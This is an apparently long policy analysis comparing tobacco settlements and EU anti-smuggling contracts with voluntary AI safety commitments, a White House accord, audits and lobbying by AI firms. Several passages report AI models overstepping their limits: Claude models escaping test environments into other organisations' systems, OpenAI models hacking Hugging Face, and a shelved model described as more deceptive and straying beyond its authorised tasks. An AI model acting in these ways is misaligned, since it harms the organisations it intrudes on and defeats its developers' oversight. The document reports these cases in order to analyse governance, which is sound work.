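Every settling state passed a version of the model law attached to the agreement. The law requires a manufacturer that hasn't joined the agreement to pay a set amount for each cigarette sold in the state into an escrow account, which a bank holds for the state's benefit. The manufacturer gets the money back after 25 years unless the state has won a judgment against it or settled with it. Without the escrow, a manufacturer outside the agreement could make quick profits and have no assets left by the time a state sued.

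The market share of the outsiders, or non-participating manufacturers (NPMs), kept growing anyway, and the NPM Adjustment arbitration panel's *Common Case Findings, State-Specific Findings for the State of Maryland* (2023) explains why. The worst flaw was a rule that let an outsider reclaim its deposit in a state, except for the small fraction that matched the state's share of the national settlement. If a company owed $10 million in deposits on its cigarette sales in a state with a 2 per cent share, it could recover $9.8 million. Outsiders therefore concentrated their sales in a few states.

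A manufacturer could also avoid the deposit by selling in a state for up to 15 months, before the first one was due, and then leaving for another state. A court could not ban it from selling until it had knowingly broken the law twice. Many of these manufacturers were abroad, where states struggled to serve legal papers or collect a judgment.

By 2005 most states had repealed the refund rule and created directories of approved brands. They could remove a manufacturer that had not paid from the directory and act against any wholesaler or shop that stocked its cigarettes. This worked better than suing a foreign company because the state had power over the shops.

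Joining the agreement did not always solve the problem either. General Tobacco, then the largest company outside the agreement, joined in 2004 and had to make back payments for its sales since 1998. It missed part of the 2006 instalment, but 42 states agreed to let it keep selling for a time. Other late joiners went bankrupt while owing money.

### Arguing over diligence

The agreement does not define diligent enforcement, so states and companies have disputed its meaning for two decades. Panels of three former federal judges decide the cases. In the dispute over 2003, New Mexico lost but New York won, and a panel ruled that New York had no duty to collect escrow on tribal sales, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *Arbitration Panel Rules in Favor of New York State* (2013). The panel for 2005 to 2007 did not issue its general findings until November 2023. It decided to consider factors such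 as inspections, lawsuits and staffing, and noted that diligence "does not require perfection".

Some states have settled to get their money sooner. According to Tobacco Reporter's *PM to Pay Washington $66M Under MSA Deal*, Washington State expects about $66 million from Philip Morris, after a $277 million settlement with other manufacturers in April 2025. The state's disputes over the years after 2015 continue.

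*Big Tobacco Market Share Is Big Concern for States*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argues that the settlement turned states into protectors of the big companies' market share. It quotes a 2003 memo in which Vermont's attorney general wrote that all states had an interest in reducing sales by companies outside the settlement. The paper describes the incentive accurately, but escrow laws also stop manufacturers from selling cigarettes at prices that leave out the cost of treating smokers, as NAAG's *Enforcing State Tobacco Laws* points out. Keeping cheap cigarettes off the market served both state budgets and public health, whereas a fall in the signatories' own sales helps only public health.

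### Europe's contracts on smuggling

The EU's agreements followed legal action against cigarette makers over smuggling and money laundering, according to Greens/EFA's *Public health*. Smugglers had been buying genuine cigarettes and reselling them without paying tax. Between 2004 and 2010, Philip Morris International, Japan Tobacco International, British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco each signed a contract with the EU and its member states.

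The companies agreed to make annual payments, which came to more than €1 billion over 12 years for Philip Morris alone. They also had to vet their customers and mark their packaging so that investigators could trace seized cigarettes through the supply chain. A company paid extra when more than 50,000 of its cigarettes, not counting counterfeits, turned up in the illegal trade, according to Tobacco Reporter's *EU assessing PMI anti-illegal trade agreement* (2015). That is only 2,500 packs, so a company had good reason to watch its distributors.

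The European Commission concluded in February 2016 that the Philip Morris agreement had "effectively met its objective". Clear The Air's *EU questions 'continued relevance' of tobacco deal* reports that seizures of the company's genuine cigarettes fell by about 85 per cent between 2006 and 2014, although the Commission could not establish that the agreement was the cause. The fall is better evidence of compliance than of effectiveness, because smugglers could have switched to counterfeits or other brands, and Europeans might then have smoked just as many untaxed cigarettes.

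Member states wanted to discuss renewing the Philip Morris agreement, but the European Parliament opposed renewal in March 2016 by 414 votes to 214, with 66 abstentions, according to its *Resolution on the tobacco agreement (PMI agreement)* (2016). The Commission let the agreement expire that July and indicated that it would not extend the other three, as Agence Europe's *Commission confirms end of agreement with Philip Morris* (2016) reported. By then the EU had passed a directive requiring its own tracking system. Philip Morris was challenging that directive in court while officials considered renewing its agreement.

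Companies and health groups also disagreed over who should run the tracking. Philip Morris had developed Codentify, a system that prints a unique code on each pack, and licensed it to its three main rivals. The companies promoted it to governments as a ready-made solution. But in 2012 the parties to the tobacco control convention adopted a protocol on illicit trade that barred governments from delegating their tracking duties to the tobacco industry. Health groups argued that this ruled out Codentify, and doubted that the system became independent when the companies sold it to a technology firm in 2016.

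The EU's system, which began tracking cigarettes in 2019, divides control between governments and manufacturers. Bodies appointed by member states issue the codes, while manufacturers pay for the data storage and choose the provider, subject to the Commission's approval. An accord that required AI developers to log their use of computing power would involve a similar choice about how much control to give the companies. The developers could build the system fastest, but they would also be the companies it was meant to check.

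### Why the companies signed

The American manufacturers signed after more than 40 states had sued them, partly to avoid the cost and uncertainty of further litigation, according to the agreement. By contrast, the reactor exporters that adopted voluntary principles in 2011 faced no such lawsuits and accepted no penalties. Companies seem to accept terms that a court can enforce because they face the threat of litigation. These examples cannot show how often lawsuits succeed, though, because companies that win in court have no reason to sign an agreement.

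In a recent example from social media, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general in August 2026, eight days into a trial over harm to children. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists terms including a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and an independent auditor. Meta had seen how much losing could cost, because New Mexico, which stayed out of the settlement, had won a $25 billion judgment against the company in a privacy case.

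Meta also tried to bind its rivals. It will pay at least $12 billion, plus another $5 billion if the states get its competitors to make similar commitments, in which case the daily limit for teenagers would also fall to one hour. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying officials to impose rules on its competitors. The tobacco settlement is a partial precedent, because it also made the states' income depend on companies that hadn't signed. But cigarette makers could pay less if those companies gained market share, whereas Meta pays more if its competitors sign.

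Such a bonus does not guarantee that rivals will accept equally strict terms. TikTok settled with Alabama a month later for $116.2 million, with another $183.8 million to come if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments weak compared with Meta's. Meta's extra payment depends on rivals accepting "substantively equivalent obligations", according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. The states and Meta may argue over that phrase, as the states and cigarette makers did over "diligently".

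### Do AI developers face a comparable threat?

On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Florida had sued in June. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry".

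The threat is smaller than the one cigarette makers faced in 1998. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that nine states have sued OpenAI, compared with 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and that seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican attorneys general. But the number of states could grow, as it did after Mississippi sued the cigarette makers alone in 1994. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, and the Meta settlement gives other states a reason to expect money.

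Even a successful case would probably produce a narrow agreement. The states' complaints mainly concern children, medical advice and misleading claims about safety, so a settlement would most likely cover age checks, parental controls and advertising. OpenAI already offers some of these, and a promise to keep them would be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) indicates that the states are also concerned about hacking. Still, courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened, so litigation is a poor way to limit the training of a model that might cause a catastrophe later.

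A settlement could make later action harder. If states gave AI developers the release that cigarette makers received, the states could lose the right to recover the costs of much larger harms in exchange for rules about today's chatbots. The terms might also become outdated quickly. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) rejects the comparison between cigarettes and Meta's constantly changing algorithms, and AI models change at least as fast. Somebody would have to test each new model, whereas a company needs to take down a billboard only once. Meta's case took almost three years from filing to settlement, and at that pace OpenAI would settle in 2029.

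### The six features in the tobacco settlements

1. Concentration: very high at first. Four companies held about 97 per cent of the American market in 1997, so the states could reach almost the whole industry with one contract.
2. Gain from the rule: larger than under the tobacco control convention. The American signatories escaped the states' lawsuits and gained states with a financial reason to act against cheaper rivals.
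3. Substitute: available for marketing, since companies could still advertise in shops and offer discounts to adults. They could also pass their payments on to smokers.
4. Visibility of breaches: good for billboards and taxed sales, but poor for smuggling, where officials see only what they seize.
5. Control of outside supply: weak until about 2005, then stronger as American states gained the power to take unapproved brands off the shelves. The European contracts could not reach counterfeiters or makers that had not signed.
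6. Power of the home regulator: strong, because courts could enforce the American agreement against any signatory. The effort that states put into policing outsiders varied widely.

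## What frontier AI developers have promised and how far they have kept it

AI developers have made most of their promises under less pressure than cigarette makers faced when they settled in 1998. Between 2023 and 2026 the leading companies signed or endorsed at least five sets of commitments, and only one, a European code of practice, is backed by fines. How well they have kept these promises is the most direct evidence of how they would treat a binding accord, especially where keeping a promise went against their interests.

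### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their own models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly on what their models can do. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) states that the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force.

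*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own publications contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.

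Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled any disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent, which is only moderately reassuring because two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Many of the disagreements arose because the commitments were vague. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what that involved.

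The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83 per cent and Google 80, while Apple came last with 13. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent for those that joined in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies 39. (The individual scores imply slightly different averages, such as 77 per cent for Forum members, but the gap is wide either way.)

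The effect of signing early is hard to separate from that of belonging to the Forum, because all six Forum members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, about the same as most later signatories. Signing early may therefore have made little difference, though one company is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first signatories' businesses better.

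Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three criteria, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

### What scoring by disclosure can miss

A company with a low score may have done the work without disclosing it. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and publishing details of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief. Some companies that scored zero on security do little model development, so they had less to protect. The 17 per cent average on security is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check companies' security than that the security is poor.

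Scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling audio and images, in many cases because they had no model that produces either. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to a consortium set up by a US government agency. The researchers could not tell whether members shared information about risks there. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platform prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

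Companies also control what they publish, much as banks under Basel II controlled their own risk estimates. OpenAI tied for the highest score. Yet in September 2026 the New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The newspaper had seen emails in which executives called for faster testing, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A study of only a company's own publications could not have found this kind of failure.

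The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Every company earned the point for describing what its models can do, but each had commercial reasons to describe this anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report their progress six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they would have done without it.

### Seoul and the European code

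At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise, and four more joined later. They included the leading American developers and companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), which the British government published, each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to publish them in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

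As written, this is the most demanding of the voluntary promises, because keeping it could require a company to give up a product. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published frameworks as of March 2025, so eight of the 20 signatories had apparently missed the deadline.

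Time magazine reported later that year that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published the first safety information about three weeks later. Google said it was keeping its promises, and no outside body had the authority to settle the dispute.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it is tied to the EU's AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A company that signs the code can follow the code to demonstrate that it complies with the act, while one that refuses must satisfy the European Commission in some other way that it complies.

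OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the act. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

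This design avoids a weakness of the American tobacco settlement, which companies outside it could undercut. Meta refused the code and so avoided its detailed procedures, but it still has the legal duties. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, so it is too early to know how strictly it will use that power.

### Government review before release

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI reported incidents during their own tests.

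On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss a framework for the government to review frontier models before release. *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that the two sides had no plans to publish the details. Smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). In September a group of advocates asked President Trump to release the framework, which is voluntary and supports an executive order he signed in June. In their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026), they object to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

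The good reasons for keeping a model's dangerous abilities secret apply less clearly to the procedure for reviewing the model. Chemical weapons inspectors protect companies' trade secrets while working under published rules. Without published rules, outsiders cannot tell whether an AI developer has followed the review process or what happens if the government objects to a release.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

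On 29 September, Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a public document titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

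*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) details the accord's four layers of controls and audits. The accord originally had no deadlines. The government's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed the first deadlines with the companies on 3 December. The table takes these deadlines from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

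| Layer | What the company promises | First deadline | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards are |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 | The team's size and powers |
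| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Whom to hire and when the work must finish |
| Board committee | Receive reports from all of these groups and ensure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | How to respond to a bad report |

The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Even the new dates leave room for delay, because the companies will only "aim" to hold the board meetings by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

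The audits also have a narrow purpose. An auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what its controls are meant to do, so a developer with weak controls could pass as long as they worked as designed. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board instead of to a regulator.

The accord could still make a difference at companies that had done less before signing it. Nvidia scored 50 per cent in the study of the 2023 commitments, and xAI had not signed them. Regular reports to directors would also record which problems the directors knew about, and that record could matter in a lawsuit. A company that publicly promises an audit and never holds one might face a claim that it misled its customers. The states' consumer protection suits against OpenAI make such a claim plausible, though nobody has tested one under the accord.

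On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that organises policy discussions, published a further set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles. They grew out of a September meeting that King Charles III held with AI leaders in Scotland. The ten principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for "prudence at the frontier" and for human accountability. It is unclear what the companies agreed to. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, citing the BBC, but the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers only to participants. The foundation also says the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

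### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given outside evaluators access on more specific terms than those in the accord. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

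OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could matter more than a redaction, because a critical report published after a release is too late to influence it.

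Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The METR staff may have similar access, but they lack the examiners' authority. The law requires a bank to admit its examiners, and their regulators can order it to change its behaviour, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's consent. Neither company's announcement gives evaluators the power to stop a release.

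Under these arrangements, the companies expose valuable secrets to outsiders and risk an embarrassing report. The arrangements also provide evidence from people who do not work for the company, which the 2023 commitments lacked. Whether this evidence is candid will become clearer once the evaluators have published findings that a company would have preferred to keep private.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

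The clearest case of a developer giving up something valuable is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (cited in Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a new flagship.

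The accord did not cause this decision, since news of the decision appeared on 28 September, the day before the signing. The Seoul commitments are a more plausible influence because they include a promise not to release models that are too risky. But OpenAI cited its own standards, which it can change.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers who let an AI agent use their email and bank accounts do not want it to exceed its instructions, and another incident like the Hugging Face hack, over which the company already faced a class action, would have been expensive. The decision is therefore good evidence that a developer will accept a short delay when it serves both safety and the developer's reputation, but weaker evidence that a developer will accept a long delay that lets a competitor take the lead.

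OpenAI has since said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said that the company would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The postponement may be less costly than it sounds, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

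Most of the earlier promises required much less of companies, which seem to have kept the least demanding ones best. All 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments described their models' abilities and joined a forum. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the point for sharing information with the government, by giving a federal institute access to their models for risk assessments. This pattern fits Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow agreements. The evidence is not conclusive, because the more demanding promises often involve confidential work, which a study of public documents is likely to miss.

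### Do promises adapt faster than law or replace it?

Supporters argue that voluntary commitments can keep up with the technology. The first White House text covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4 and DALL-E 2. A company that lagged behind the leaders could therefore have released new models without triggering its promises. Two months later the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best. Congress could hardly have amended a law that quickly. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House task force report.

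Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and follow similar rules in several countries. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) regards the accord as a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

But companies can loosen their promises as quickly as they can tighten them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Binding rules can also be flexible. The parties to the Montreal Protocol brought forward deadlines for CFCs without ratifying a new treaty, and the EU's code can change without an amendment to the AI Act. Speed therefore gives voluntary commitments an advantage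 over ordinary legislation, but a smaller one over laws that let regulators update the details.

Critics worry that governments will use companies' promises as an excuse not to legislate. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation was in place, but three years later the federal government has responded to a run of serious incidents with another voluntary document. The new accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps" over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, both called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

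It is harder to establish that the promises caused the lack of federal law. Trump opposes such legislation and Congress has been deadlocked, so there might have been none anyway. Voluntary commitments also did not stop the EU from passing the AI Act, or several American states from passing frontier AI safety laws. The sponsors of three of those state laws called the recent incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Promises probably displace law most where a government is already reluctant to act, because it can cite them as something it has done.

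## What AI companies stand to gain or lose from binding rules, and how they lobby

Binding rules on AI would affect at least four kinds of company. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that stay on computers they control, so they earn more when they can release a better model sooner. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, depend for their sales on how fast the other companies expand. Companies that release open-weight models cannot charge for every use of them and usually earn money from hosting or related products. Some companies fit several of these descriptions. Google, for example, develops models, rents out computing power and designs chips.

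### Money already committed

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Their combined total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. They and Oracle have also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

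A cap on training would reduce what AI companies can earn from their data centres, while they would still owe rent and interest. Money already spent is not in itself a reason to oppose a rule, because it is gone either way. Suppose a developer pays $10 billion a year for computing power under long leases and uses half of it for training. A rule that halves its training leaves it with spare capacity costing $2.5 billion a year. If it can earn back 60 per cent of that by serving customers or subletting, it loses $1 billion every year until the leases end. By comparison, if a 30-day safety review delayed a model that would add $3 billion a year in sales, the developer would lose about $250 million once.

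A cap on training would cost a company less if demand for its existing models were strong, because the same chips can often run models as well as train them. It would also cost less if the company had not yet signed its leases, because it could plan around the cap. DuPont had an easier choice because CFCs were a small part of its business.

Local opposition may limit data-centre construction before any accord does. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of planned American capacity (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Analysts still expected strong capital spending in 2027 (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

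### Three possible duties

Having to test models and admit auditors would mostly delay a developer's revenue, since it can keep selling its previous model. It could also slow the developer's own research. The voluntary review that companies agreed on with the White House in August can last up to 30 days and would limit employees' access to the model, according to Nolan. Developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments, so a month of limited access could matter more than late sales.

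Companies that already test their models thoroughly would gain from a binding duty to test, because their rivals would have to pay for testing too. Makers of closed models might also gain, since customers may prefer a "government-approved" product. If there are too few testers, releases could be delayed or the tests could become a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster than private assessment while there are only about five frontier developers, but that the testing agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

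A duty to protect model weights would cost money for a developer that keeps its weights private, but the developer would lose few sales and its most valuable asset would be safer from theft. Cloud companies could sell the secure hosting. Judging by what they disclosed, developers nevertheless did worse on security than on any other promise they made in 2023, perhaps because other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft. A strict version of this duty would ban the product of a company that publishes its weights. The company would have to sell access through its own servers instead, competing directly with OpenAI and Google.

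A cap on training would reduce revenue along the whole supply chain. Nvidia would be especially exposed, because a customer that stops expanding needs only replacement chips. Cloud companies could rent their capacity to other users, and developers could sell more access to existing models, or sell specialised versions of them and software built around them.

Different kinds of caps would benefit different developers. A limit on how fast models may improve would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. A fixed ceiling on ability or computing power would let rivals catch up, after which prices would probably fall.

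### Does any developer have DuPont's incentive?

DuPont expected limits on CFCs to create a new market for its substitutes. No AI developer can expect a cap on training to do the same for it, because it already sells most of the products it could offer instead.

Developers' valuations also depend on growth. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. It puts revenue in the American AI market at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, more than $100 billion this year. Together, the two companies are worth roughly 20 times the market's revenue this year. Both are preparing to go public, which makes this a bad time for them to accept slower growth.

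The best commercial argument for a cap on training is that it could save every developer money, since each trains larger models partly because its rivals do. This might appeal to Alphabet and Meta, whose building programmes have pushed them into negative free cash flow. But competitors who agree among themselves to train less could face an antitrust case, so they would probably need a government to impose or authorise the limit. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI developers raised antitrust in their lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

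Developers that already test have more reason to support mandatory testing, but mainly if the requirement is close to their current practice. Downs and colleagues would call such a requirement shallow.

### Do large developers want to burden small ones?

Some critics see a commercial motive in AI companies' support for regulation. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, saying that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". This is plausible because fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. An audit programme costing $20 million a year would take 0.2 per cent of revenue from a company earning $10 billion, but 4 per cent from one earning $500 million.

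Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. The June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI, applied some of its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the news service ArcaMax. The burden of those duties would fall hardest on challengers just above the threshold.

Anthropic's own proposal fits poorly with the criticism that AI companies seek rules to weigh down smaller rivals. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let auditors certify themselves, and one legal expert predicted that they would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). A company trying to burden smaller rivals would have more reason to ask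 for expensive audits. The criticism is stronger for rules on open weights, which could remove a competing business model altogether.

### Registered lobbying

Anthropic spent $1.56 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, up from $560,000 (Fortune, 2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, OpenAI $1.2 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and Meta $5.99 million, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

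Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter. Its figures imply a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, while Stan's add up to $4.4 million, so the watchdog group apparently counts more spending than Stan does.

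These sums are tiny compared with the investments they protect. Meta spent $26.3 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is less than 0.02 per cent of its maximum capital budget for 2026. Olson's theory predicts heavy lobbying when a few companies have so much at stake, and Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025.

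The totals do not show what companies asked for. Anthropic and OpenAI reported lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, defence purchases and cybersecurity. Anthropic also lobbied on export controls and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Campaign spending shows the industry's divisions more clearly. By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates) had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Of that, groups favouring light regulation spent $27.9 million and groups favouring safeguards spent $44.4 million.

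Leading the Future, the main network on the first side, wants one federal law to replace state rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants binding rules for frontier developers. A safety campaigner told Project On Government Oversight in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is wrong by the campaign figures, although much of the money for safeguards came from a developer.

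Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The Democrats backed by Public First won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave, and the candidates' parties alone explain most of these results. In an earlier Democratic primary in New York, the AI safety legislator Alex Bores lost after Leading the Future attacked him, despite a $10 million effort to support him by groups linked to Anthropic. The election may still influence Congress. Hashim expects its members to fear the industry's campaign groups less, and AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation.

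### State laws and the federal bills

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Much of the industry's lobbying has been for pre-emption, the replacement of such laws with a federal one. Anthropic endorsed California's law in 2025, but its leaked draft of a federal law would override the laws of all three states. After criticism, its head of federal affairs said the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

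*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power over developers | Overrides state frontier laws? |
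|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Government can block a model, but sets no binding safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developer needs approval before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, liability, and limits on the growth of capabilities or training inputs | No |
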